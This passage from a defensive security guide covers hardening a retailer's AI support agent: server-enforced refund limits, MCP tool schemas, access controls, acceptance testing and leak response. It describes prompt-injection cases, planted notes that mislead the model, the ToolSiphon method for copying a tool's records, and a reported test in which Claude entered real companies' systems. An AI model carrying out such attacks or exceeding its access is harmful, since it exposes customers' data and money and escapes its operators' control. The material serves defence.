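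The order number has to stay, because a customer may have several orders. The server searches for it only among the signed-in customer's orders, so another customer's order number is useless. The Model Context Protocol gives similar advice about handles, the identifiers that a server returns for use in later calls. It calls a handle "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's permission every time.

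The server also checks whether the request makes sense. If the model gives "not_delivered" as the reason, the server can look at the delivery company's record. It can't check whether the mugs broke, so a dishonest customer can still make a false claim, as in any shop.

### Repeated calls, results and errors

Suppose the server approves the refund, but the connection breaks before the harness receives the confirmation. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client to resend a lost request with a new request number, so the server can't recognise the repeat by its number and might pay twice. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that the protocol doesn't itself make repeated operations harmless.

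The item number prevents duplicate refunds. Each item in an order has its own number, even if the customer bought two identical lamps, and the server records at most one refund per item. A second refund call for the same item returns the result of the first. This works whether the harness repeated the call after a fault or the model repeated it because a customer urged it to.

The new tool returns only a status and an amount, whereas the old one could return whatever the payment service sent back. A tool definition in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can include an output schema, which here fixes these two fields. MCP requires the server's structured results to match the schema and recommends that clients check them. If an engineer later adds a fraud score by mistake, a harness that makes this check can reject the result before the model reads it.

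Error messages need the same care. The protocol recommends passing a tool's errors to the model to help it correct its next call, so customers may see them too. The server returns the same message, "Order or item not found", when an order doesn't exist and when it belongs to someone else. Otherwise a customer could use the tool to find real order numbers. With 600,000 orders and 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, about one random guess in 167 would match a real order. If the database fails, the server writes the details to the engineers' log and sends the model only a message that the service is unavailable.

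The new definition looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "title": "Issue refund",
  "description": "Requests a refund for one item in the signed-in customer's order. The server sets the amount and may pass the request to staff. A repeated request does not pay twice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number from find_order"
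      },
      "item_number": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Item number from find_order"
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "wrong_item", "other"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_number", "item_number", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
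      "status": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["approved", "sent_to_staff"]
      },
      "amount_usd": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["status", "amount_usd"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The engineers can now delete the two lines about the $50 limit and the one about checking for earlier refunds from the system prompt. The model finds the order, requests the refund and tells the customer the result. It makes two tool calls instead of four, so the harness sends the conversation to the model three times instead of five. The customer's record also never enters the conversation.

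### Enforcing the $50 limit

Suppose a customer has bought ten lamps at $50 each and wants all $500 back without staff reviewing the claim. With the old tool and the limit only in the prompt, nothing would stop the payment once the customer got the model to make one call for $500.

A server that checks each refund against a $50 limit would reject that call but accept ten separate refunds of $50. The customer doesn't need prompt injection to get them, since a helpful model might refund ten broken lamps one at a time.

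To stop this, the server has to add up earlier refunds. The retailer allows $50 of automatic refunds per order and $100 per customer in any 24 hours:

```python
def issue_refund(session, order_number, item_number, reason):
    customer = session.customer_number
    with lock(customer):
        item = find_item(customer, order_number, item_number)
        if item is None:
            return error("Order or item not found.")
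        if item.refund:
            return item.refund

        amount = price_paid(item)
        order_total = automatic_refunds(order=order_number) + amount
        day_total = automatic_refunds(customer=customer, hours=24) + amount

        if order_total <= 50 and day_total <= 100:
            status = "approved"
        else:
            status = "sent_to_staff"
        return save_refund(item, amount, reason, status)
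```

The lock makes a customer's second call wait until the server has saved the first. Without it, two calls arriving together could both read a total of $0 and pass. A separate program pays the approved refunds. It sends each refund's unique number to the payment service, which can use it to recognise a repeated payment request if it supports this.

| Where the limit applies | What the customer can get without staff |
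|---|---|
| Only in the prompt | $500 in one call, if the model agrees |
| On the server, for each call alone | $500 in ten calls |
| On the server, for each order | $50 on this order, but another $50 on every other order |
| On the server, for each order and each 24 hours | $50 on this order, and $100 in 24 hours across all orders |

Even with the daily limit, someone with enough orders could get up to $3,000 in automatic refunds in 30 days, and a person with ten accounts gets ten daily limits. The retailer can add a monthly limit and a shop-wide limit on automatic refunds. One attacker could use up the shop-wide limit and make honest customers wait for staff, but an alarm set well below that limit would give staff time to intervene.

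Moving a limit into code also makes it slower to change, because a code change needs testing and a release, while a manager can edit a prompt in a minute. To avoid this delay, the retailer can keep the two amounts in a settings table that managers can edit and the agent can't.

### Rules in a gateway

Some companies put such rules in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that checks written into many separate tools become hard to audit. AWS's gateway uses Cedar, a language for permission rules that people can read and software can analyse. The analysis can detect a rule that never allows anything, or show that a change has made a rule more permissive. In one of AWS's examples, an engineer adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products. The rule looks stricter, but it now allows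 an order for 73 of these products that it used to block.

Cedar can't enforce the retailer's totals by itself, because it can't store or add up earlier requests. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule for a refund tool that checks the user's name and the amount of a single call, so ten calls under the limit would all pass. The rule also contains a small mistake that is easy to make with limits, allowing only amounts below $500 when the stated requirement is $500 or less.

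The reliability of a gateway rule also depends on where its values come from. AWS notes that a customer's tier can come from the sign-in token, which the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's call. But another AWS example rule blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it takes that date from the tool's input. A customer who got the model to supply a more recent date would pass this check, so the refund tool behind the gateway would need to look up the real date.

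The retailer has only four tools, so it can keep its rules in the server code. A company with dozens could use a gateway to control who may call each tool, and leave checks on totals and dates to the code that has access to the records.

### Thresholds that still deserve secrecy

The retailer can now publish its $50 and $100 limits. Some customers will make false claims just below them, but the limits cap the loss even when a thief knows them.

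Fraud signals, their weights and the exact thresholds that trigger a review should still be kept secret after the server enforces them. Suppose the retailer sends a claim to staff when a customer has reported three broken items in 60 days, or when the delivery address changed shortly before the order. Someone who knows these rules can avoid a review by making only two claims in 60 days and leaving the address unchanged.

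The model doesn't need any of these signals. The server can check them and return "sent_to_staff", the same status it uses for refunds above a limit. A customer whose $20 claim goes to staff may still guess that something looked suspicious, because $20 is below both limits. The retailer can make this guess less reliable by also sending some small claims to staff at random. At 40 small refunds a day, a 5% sample would add two cases a day.

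Customers can work out part of a secret rule by watching which claims get through. OWASP gives a similar warning about restrictions in general. The public limits still apply, so the retailer loses some early warning but keeps its cap on refunds.

### Narrow tools and general ones

The refund tool does one thing. A general tool, such as one that accepts any database query, lets the agent answer questions that nobody planned for. An employee could ask which suppliers' lamps break most often without waiting for an engineer to write a new tool.

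Making a general tool safe to disclose is much harder. The model needs the database layout to write queries, so the layout enters its context. If the tool connects through one shared account, a query can also return anything that account can read. Similar blanket access caused the GitHub leak that Beretta and colleagues described, according to the NSA.

When the model writes its own queries, the database can still return only the rows that the signed-in user may see, provided it can identify that user. Oracle describes a design in which the MCP server and its database connection both use that user's identity. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* explains that the database can then filter rows by user or role and record who ran each query.

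This protection requires a correct rule for every table, including tables that engineers add later. The database also needs time limits on queries, because a badly written one can slow it down for everyone. The retailer gives customers only narrow tools and lets its analysts run free-form queries on a read-only copy that contains no names or addresses.

### Showing each role its own tools

Staff who use the support agent need a refund-approval tool that customers must not call. The MCP server could show every tool to everyone and refuse forbidden calls, or list only the tools a user's role permits.

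AWS's gateway can omit a tool from the list it gives the model if the gateway's rules would always deny that tool. AWS argues that a model can't try to call a tool it has no information about. Filtering the list reduces failed calls and keeps staff tools out of a customer's chat, but an attacker may learn a tool's name elsewhere, for instance from a former employee. OpenFGA's *MCP server authorization*, a guide from an open-source permissions project, recommends both filtering the list and checking permissions on every call.

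Filtered lists also complicate caching. MCP servers now have to mark each tool list as public or private, which determines whether shared caches may store it. If an engineer marks the staff list as public, a shared cache could deliver it to a customer's chat.

| Choice | Usefulness | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | No answer to questions that no tool covers | New code and checks for each task |
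| Free queries through a shared account | Answers to almost any question | Little, but one mistake exposes everything the account can read |
| Free queries under the user's identity | Answers to most questions about data the user may see | A row rule for every table, and time limits |
| All tools shown to everyone | The model can explain what other roles can do, but may attempt calls that fail | One list |
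| Only the role's tools shown | Shorter prompts and fewer failed calls | One list per role to test, and careful caching |

### Copying data through permitted questions

Ownership checks don't protect data that every customer may read. Suppose the retailer adds a tool that searches 200 care and repair guides written by its staff. Any customer may read any guide, but a competitor might want all 200.

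Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, measured how much of such a collection someone could copy through ordinary chat. They built agents with ten tools each: the target, two with related functions and seven unrelated ones. The target tool had 200 records behind it, taken from one of six public datasets, including medical consultations, marketing emails and legal texts. Their attacking program, ToolSiphon, could send 200 questions and received only the agent's final answers.

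ToolSiphon had to go through the agent's model to reach the records, which caused two difficulties. The model might call a related tool instead of the target, and it might shorten a detailed question to a general search term, so that different questions returned the same records.

To reach the right tool, ToolSiphon looks for phrases that describe the target but not its rivals. It scores each phrase as follows:

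score = similarity to the target's description − highest similarity to a related tool's phrases

A phrase with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 scores only 0.1, while one with 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.4 and is more likely to lead the model to the target. To reach new records, the program asks about names, numbers and other short details from earlier answers. The model tends to keep such details in its search terms.

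ToolSiphon recovered an average of 74.3% of the records, or about 149 of 200. A record counted as recovered only if another model judged that the recovered text was the same record and kept its core information. The best earlier method recovered 47.0% and found little new after 50 to 70 questions.

These figures assume that the attacker has rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. Without them, ToolSiphon generated plausible rival tools and recovered 66.3%. The descriptions therefore raised recovery by 8 percentage points, so leaked tool definitions gave the attacker a small but measurable benefit.

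For the medical records, the researchers also compared ToolSiphon with ordinary questions from two public collections:

| Questions | Medical records recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 from HealthQA, a public collection of health questions | 24% |
| 200 from MedQA, which has expert-level questions | 41% |
| 1,000 from MedQA | 53% |
| 200 from ToolSiphon, without the other tools' descriptions | 74% |
| 200 from ToolSiphon, with the other tools' descriptions | 82% |

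Even ordinary expert questions revealed two-fifths of the collection. An operator can't prevent that without making the tool useless, but it can try to stop someone from getting the rest.

The collections were small, with one question available per record. ToolSiphon did about as well with 500 records, but its share fell at 700 and 1,000 because it still had only 200 questions. The result is therefore more worrying for a few hundred valuable guides than for a database of 600,000 orders.

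### What permissions and filters prevented

Zang and colleagues also divided the records into three membership levels and had the server filter them by the user's account. ToolSiphon recovered no records above the attacker's level in any of the nine combinations tested, but it still recovered an average of 68.6% of the records the attacker was allowed to see. The absence of forbidden records also helps to rule out the possibility that the agent's model had memorised these public datasets in training, because some of those records would then probably have appeared.

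Many tools may lack such permissions. The researchers used a language model to read the documentation of 4,626 data-access tools, and for 56.2% of them it mentioned no restrictions by user, role or record. Some tools may have undocumented checks, so the researchers also had Claude Code inspect the source code of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents. It found no such checks in 76.2% of the plugins, although the services behind them may have their own.

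Defences that check one message at a time were less effective. A filter for words such as "copy" and "repeat" lowered recovery of the medical records only from 82% to 77%, because ToolSiphon's questions look like normal requests. An instruction in the system prompt to refuse extraction lowered it to 58%. Stricter parameters lowered recovery by about 7 points on average.

### Limits on volume and repetition

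The attack is visible in the whole series of questions, so the server needs to count a customer's tool calls across chats. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls but doesn't set a number or define whose calls to count. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a gateway that inspects tool calls, includes a limit for each agent. The retailer has one agent serving all its customers, so that limit would restrict them as a group, and the server has to count by customer to slow one person down.

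The count should include distinct records as well as calls. A customer who asks five times about cleaning the same lamp makes five calls but sees only one guide. Zang and colleagues found that ordinary questions keep returning to the same parts of a collection, while ToolSiphon steadily reaches new ones. A limit on distinct guides would therefore affect someone copying the collection much more than an ordinary customer.

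Suppose the retailer allows each customer 20 different guides a day. Copying all 200 would take at least ten days with one account, which gives staff time to notice. With ten accounts it would take one day, so the retailer should also watch for several new accounts that together read the whole collection. These times are calculated, since Zang and colleagues didn't test limits of this kind.

The server can also return less per request. A customer who asks how to remove limescale needs only one paragraph of the guide. Shorter results save tokens too, but the agent may miss a warning elsewhere in the guide, so the server should include safety advice with every paragraph it returns.

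### Following information from one tool to another

An agent can leak data between tools even when each tool enforces its own rules correctly. In the GitHub attack, the agent had permission to read the private repositories and to write to the public one, and the harm came from doing both in the same task.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a gateway that all calls between an agent and its MCP servers must pass through. A developer or administrator labels each tool's sources and destinations as high or low in confidentiality. Optional labels list what else the tool needs, such as particular folders or network addresses, and an operator can use these labels to restrict the tool's container.

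SAMOS tracks a confidentiality level for each session and updates it after each tool call. In the GitHub case study, reading the public issues sets the session's level to low. When the attacker's text then leads the agent to try to read a private repository, SAMOS blocks the call because the repository's data is confidential and the session's level is low.

To do so, the gateway has to identify the repository as private. But GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories, so one fixed label can't describe it. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool return a label with each result or splitting it into one tool for public files and another for private ones. Being able to label each tool accurately is another reason to keep tools narrow, though the agent then has to choose the right one.

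The case study covers one attack and doesn't measure how often SAMOS would stop attacks or interrupt legitimate work. SAMOS could interrupt quite a lot of legitimate work. For example, the same block would stop a developer who wants to check a public bug report against private code. Ntousakis proposes using a separate agent and session when a task needs material from another level.

SAMOS also assumes that the tools are trustworthy and that people label them correctly by hand. It starts a new session whenever a client connects to a server, but the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol. A gateway with this design now needs its own method of recognising which calls belong to the same chat.

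Two levels are too few for the retailer. A customer's address is confidential, but the customer may see it and a marketplace seller may not. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that can express this by listing who may read each piece of data. When the agent combines several pieces, only people on all the lists may read the result. For a chat that includes an order and the customer's record, the calculation would be:

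{customer, staff, seller} ∩ {customer, staff} = {customer, staff}

The seller isn't in the result, so the gateway would block a message to the seller or ask a person to approve it. Microsoft's design also records whether data comes from a trusted source. In its version of the GitHub case, the agent may read both the public issue and the private code but can't then post to the public repository. This would let the developer compare the bug report with the code, as long as the answer stays private.

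Microsoft worked with GitHub so that GitHub's MCP server can return such labels, but operators have to switch them on. Support in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and covers only some of the server's tools. For each tool on a server without labels, engineers using Microsoft's gateway have to write an output schema and a labelling function, and write or choose a policy.

The retailer's customer data can reach sellers only through the message about damaged goods, which the server already builds from a fixed template, so labels would add work without much benefit. Labels are more useful for an office assistant that reads mail, files and chats and can send messages to anyone, because engineers can't write a template for every message it might send.

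## Testing a deployment and responding to a leak

The retailer's engineers have cleared out the sandbox, restricted the keys' permissions and moved the refund rules to the server. A manager now has to decide whether the agent can go live again, and shouldn't rely only on the engineers' account of their work. The manager can also check the finished system against an acceptance test, a fixed set of conditions it must meet.

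### What the tester receives

The retailer hires a tester who had no part in building the system and gives them a shell (a direct command line) in a copy of the live sandbox. The copy has the same image, user account, network rules and tools, but with invented customers and a test payment account. The tester also gets the full system prompt and every tool definition, and has three days to find out what harm someone could do with them.

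Giving the tester the system prompt and tool definitions makes the result easier to interpret. If the tester had to extract them first, a failure might only mean that the tester ran out of time or ideas. The engineers already assume that customers can obtain both, so the test starts there.

Before the tester begins, the engineers have to confirm that the copy can't reach real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes testing in which Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulated environment without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the environment connected. Claude treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. A human tester with the same wrong information could make the same mistake.

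To confirm this, engineers should try each network route out of the sandbox and watch for the traffic at the other end, for example on their own DNS server. Reading the network settings isn't enough. In BeyondTrust's demonstration against AWS, the sandbox still reported that network access was disabled while the researchers were copying files out through DNS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. Gebala ran one script in all three of AgentCore's network modes that looked up internal and outside names, tried to connect to them, called an AWS service and tried both versions of the metadata service. The retailer can write a similar script and run it after every change.

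### Four conditions for passing

| Condition | How the tester checks it | What would fail at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| No reusable key | Tries every credential from another computer, and again after the chat ends | A database key in an environment variable |
| No other customer's data | Opens chats for two invented customers and searches each sandbox and its tool results for a phrase planted in the other's records | Last month's orders in a shared folder |
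| No server code without a stated reason | Compares the company's own files, including compiled programs, with the engineers' list | The refund code in a copied project folder |
| No business rule that fails once known | Reads every rule and tries to get more than it permits | A $50 limit that exists only in the prompt |

The sandbox needs a session token, so the first condition is about whether that token can be reused. The token passes if the retailer's services reject it both when it is sent from any other computer and when it is sent after the chat has ended.

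Anyone who wants to keep a server code file in the sandbox should identify the program that loads it and explain what would stop working without it. A possible need for it in debugging is not enough.

Testing the fourth condition takes the most imagination. The tester might request ten $50 refunds on one order, then spread them over several orders, then send two requests at once. The manager can also give the tester the retailer's secret fraud signals and ask how much more money someone could get with them. The agent passes if the answer is still at most $100 in 24 hours.

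The manager should ask for the raw output, the version number of the image and a list of everything the tester tried. Without that list, a report with no findings could mean either a sound system or a superficial test.

### Exact checks and sampled checks

Testers can run exact checks on file lists, permissions, network exits and most server rules. These checks give the same result each time on the same version, so one failure is enough to reject the release. Testers can also skip the model, for example by sending a $500 refund request straight to the server. This is quicker than persuading the model to make the call, and it tests the rule that protects the money.

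A few server faults, such as a missing lock in the refund code, depend on timing. Engineers can test for them reliably by pausing one call until a second arrives.

Behavior that depends on the model's wording needs to be tested over many chats, because the same message can produce different answers. For example, a marketplace seller who wants fewer refunds might plant a note in its orders saying that its broken goods aren't refundable. If the model repeats this, a customer may give up a valid claim. The server can't block the false answer, because the agent gives it without calling the refund tool. The tester therefore runs 300 chats about orders with planted notes and counts how often the agent misinforms the customer.

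### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose none of the 300 attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no success at all is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The tester finds the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 attempts would have produced at least one success about 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes. A single success in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

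Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the harm. If 200 customers ask about orders with planted notes, a 1% rate means about two false answers, which staff can correct. But at the same rate, an attacker who can keep trying has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. The retailer couldn't accept those odds for a database key, so the test requires that the key be absent instead of measuring how often the model reveals it.

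The calculation also fails if the attempts aren't independent. The tester may have written 30 notes and used each one ten times. If each note either always works or never does, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption more seriously, because they reword the request after each refusal and their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first. JustAsk did this by choosing its next strategy according to earlier results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The 1% figure covers only the kinds of notes in the sample, and this finding is a reason not to apply it to a determined attacker.

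To estimate the risk from adaptive attackers, the retailer would have to count each tester's whole effort as one attempt. If ten testers each worked independently for a day and all failed, the upper limit on the share of similar testers who would succeed would still be 26%. Few companies can pay for enough testers to lower that limit to 1%. The manager should therefore ask for both the count from the fixed sample and an account of what an adaptive tester achieved in a stated time.

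### When to test again

The retailer repeats the test whenever the image, the tools or the permissions change. The build system can run the exact checks automatically, but a person must also consider how someone might combine a new tool with the existing ones. After a change to the model or the prompt, the retailer must run new sampled checks, because the old results came from testing a different agent.

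A test result can also go out of date even if the retailer changes nothing. AWS withdrew its first fix for the DNS exit after two weeks, according to Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter*. A customer who tested during those two weeks would have recorded the exit as closed before it reopened. Hackread also notes that the Code Interpreter relies on more than 270 third-party packages, and an update to any of them could introduce a flaw.

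MCP software changes quickly too. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the protocol. Developers had released fixes for the five it had made public, but many of those it had reported privately still had no fix in late November. The retailer therefore runs its exact checks every night, even when its engineers have released nothing new.

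### Decoy keys and marked text

Between tests, decoys can reveal that someone is reading things they shouldn't. A decoy key looks real but gives no access, and the service that recognises it raises an alert when anyone tries it. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, which sells such decoys, told Hackread that operators should put decoy cloud keys, decoy storage paths and DNS sinkholes in the sandbox. A DNS sinkhole answers suspicious lookups itself, so they never reach the attacker's server. Varadarajan expects a capable agent to find such decoys by doing its job well.

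The harness gives each of the retailer's sandboxes a different decoy key and records which chat received it. The engineers don't tell the tester about the decoys, so the manager can also find out whether the alert works.

Marked prompt text is an unusual but harmless phrase in the system prompt. The harness searches the agent's replies for it, and the retailer occasionally searches the web for it. The engineers use one phrase in the copy sent to the model and another in the copy in their code repository, and they change both each month. If the prompt appears online, the engineers can tell from the phrase which copy leaked and roughly when.

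| Alert | What it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A login attempt with a decoy key | Someone obtained the key from a particular sandbox and tried it | Who did it, and what else they read |
| A request for a decoy storage path | A program found the path and followed it | Whether the program was hostile or the model was just exploring |
| A lookup that reaches the DNS sinkhole | A program tried to resolve a name it didn't need | Whether the name carried data; a package may have been checking for updates |
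| The marked phrase in a reply | The model repeated that part of the prompt word for word | How much of the rest it disclosed |
| The marked phrase on a public website | Someone has an exact copy of at least that part | Who took it, and whether they used it |

The absence of alerts is only weak evidence that nothing has leaked. An attacker may recognise a decoy and avoid it, and a paraphrase or translation of the prompt won't contain the marked phrase.

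### Logs outside the sandbox

A program with code access can alter or delete any log that its account can write to. The retailer therefore keeps these records elsewhere:

- every message, tool call and result, with the versions of the image, prompt and tool definitions in use
- every program sent to a sandbox, and its output
- every request to the broker and the MCP server, including the ones they refused
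- name lookups and blocked connections
- every use of a key at the database and the payment service, with the source address and the number of records read

Companies may overlook database logs because the database isn't part of the agent, but only those logs can show what someone read with a stolen key.

The logs also need protection because they contain customers' messages and may contain keys that a program has printed. The retailer removes anything that looks like a key before storing an entry, and lets only a few engineers read the logs. It keeps conversations for 90 days and records of key use for a year, because a company may not learn of a leak for months.

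### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral's test of Anthropic's systems led to a public dispute about how serious the findings were and whether the testers had followed the rules. Cathedral, founded by four former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against the systems under a programme that rewards researchers for finding flaws. The agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in, according to a draft Cathedral report described in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages.

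The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for work such as sales and human resources. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that the suppliers' names and the exact vulnerabilities are not public.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It also said they had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12-hour figure does not include those days.

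Cathedral called its findings a wake-up call for every American company, while Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated their implications for national security. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, to review the report. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Post's story, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though connected third-party software is a difficult problem for everyone.

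Cathedral sells security services to the government and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so both companies have an interest in how outsiders see the case. They largely agree on what the agents accessed. Stamos's view seems the most reasonable, because salaries and internal messages are a serious loss even if the models and customers' conversations stayed safe.

It is harder to judge how well Anthropic's monitoring worked. A spokesperson quoted by Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, said that it flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. This doesn't show how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a repair, and informed federal officials.

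Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Outsiders can't tell who is right without a full record of what the agents opened. Under the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, researchers must go no further than they need to prove a flaw, keep no data and report any they reach by accident. They must also add their username to each request, which helps the company tell a test from an attack.

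Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, does not cover systems that other companies run, even those at an Anthropic web address. A researcher who follows a connection from Anthropic into a supplier's system could therefore go outside the policy's scope without noticing.

The retailer can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on the rules in writing before its own test. The rules should list which suppliers' systems the tester may enter, with each supplier's consent, and require the tester to keep a complete log of commands and stop after reaching one record. The retailer should also check which other software has a key to its order database, because an attacker could enter through a delivery or accounting program without going through the agent.

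### The first ten minutes of a leak

Suppose the test succeeds and the agent goes live. Six weeks later, an engineer looking for a fault in the broker copies the order database key and the refund server's settings file into the interior designers' sandbox. An urgent release then skips the automatic checks. Someone using a designer's account prints every file and environment variable their program can read. The database is hosted in the cloud and accepts connections from any address, so the key also works from this person's own computer. They start copying orders at 10:04. At 10:06 they try the decoy key, which alerts the engineer on duty.

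The engineer follows a fixed order: stop the session, revoke the keys, preserve the logs, find out what was readable and what was used, repair the rules that depended on secrecy, and notify the people affected.

To stop the person from reading more through the agent, the engineer closes the chat, blocks the account and stops every other sandbox that runs the same image, since those contain the key too. The sandbox's memory and temporary files may show what the person ran, but the retailer normally deletes a sandbox when its chat ends, so the engineer needs a separate command to freeze it.

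But the copying continues because it no longer depends on the sandbox. At 10:09 the engineer runs a prepared script that revokes the order key and closes all connections opened with it. Some databases keep existing connections open after a password changes, so revoking the key alone might not have stopped the copying. The engineer also revokes every other credential the sandbox could read, without waiting for evidence that someone has used it.

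At 1,000 orders a second, the person has already copied 300,000 orders, half of the database, and would have copied the rest by 10:14. If a company held a meeting before revoking the key, the person would probably copy the entire database.

### Finding out what was lost

The engineer next suspends automatic log deletion and copies the logs to storage that the usual administrators can't change, because outsiders may demand them later. After OpenAI's systems broke into other companies in 2026, 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to keep its records of the incidents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

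The engineers then use the image version and the frozen sandbox to list what the sandbox's programs could read. They make a separate list of what someone used, mostly from the logs of the services that accept each key.

| Item | Readable? | Evidence of use | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database key | Yes | 300,000 orders read from an unknown address | Replaces the key and accepts connections only from its own servers |
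| Refund settings, including fraud signals | Yes | None, but reading a file may leave no trace | Assumes the person has a copy |
| Designer's own order history | Yes | Eight requests through the broker | Asks the designer whether they made them |
| Session token | Yes | Used only from the sandbox | Confirms that it has expired |
| Payment key | No | None | Checks the payment log anyway |

The engineers also check every other chat that used the faulty image, because another person could have taken the key earlier and used it more slowly. If a log is missing, they assume someone copied everything readable.

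### Repairing more than the prompt

The engineers remove the key and the settings file from the image and ensure that urgent releases can't skip the checks. They then consider each rule in the stolen file. The $50 and $100 limits can stay, because the server enforces them. But the person now knows that three claims in 60 days lead to a review, so the retailer changes its fraud signals and rechecks recent claims that stayed just below the old thresholds. The new version has to pass the acceptance test before it goes live.

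Rewriting a leaked system prompt and adding a stronger instruction not to disclose it does not, by itself, fix the problem. The attacker still has the old text and can probably get the new one the same way. In the retailer's original design, the server did not enforce the limit stated in the prompt, so lowering it from $50 to $40 would have changed only the number the attacker could read.

Deleting a key from the prompt keeps it from future readers, but anyone who already has a copy can use it until the operator revokes it.

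### Telling the people affected

The retailer sends notifications last because it first has to know whom to tell, but it can't always wait for a complete investigation. European Union law normally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to inform the regulator, so the retailer starts drafting its notices on the first day and corrects them as it learns more.

The people affected by a leak may not find out unless someone tells them. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic contacted the three organisations its models had entered during testing, two said they hadn't detected the activity. The retailer's customers are even less likely to notice that someone has copied their orders.

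The retailer writes to everyone whose order the person copied, and to the designer, whose account may have been stolen. The message lists the copied details and warns about requests for payment that quote a real order number. The retailer shouldn't reassure customers that there is "no evidence of misuse", because its logs can't record what the person does with the orders after copying them.
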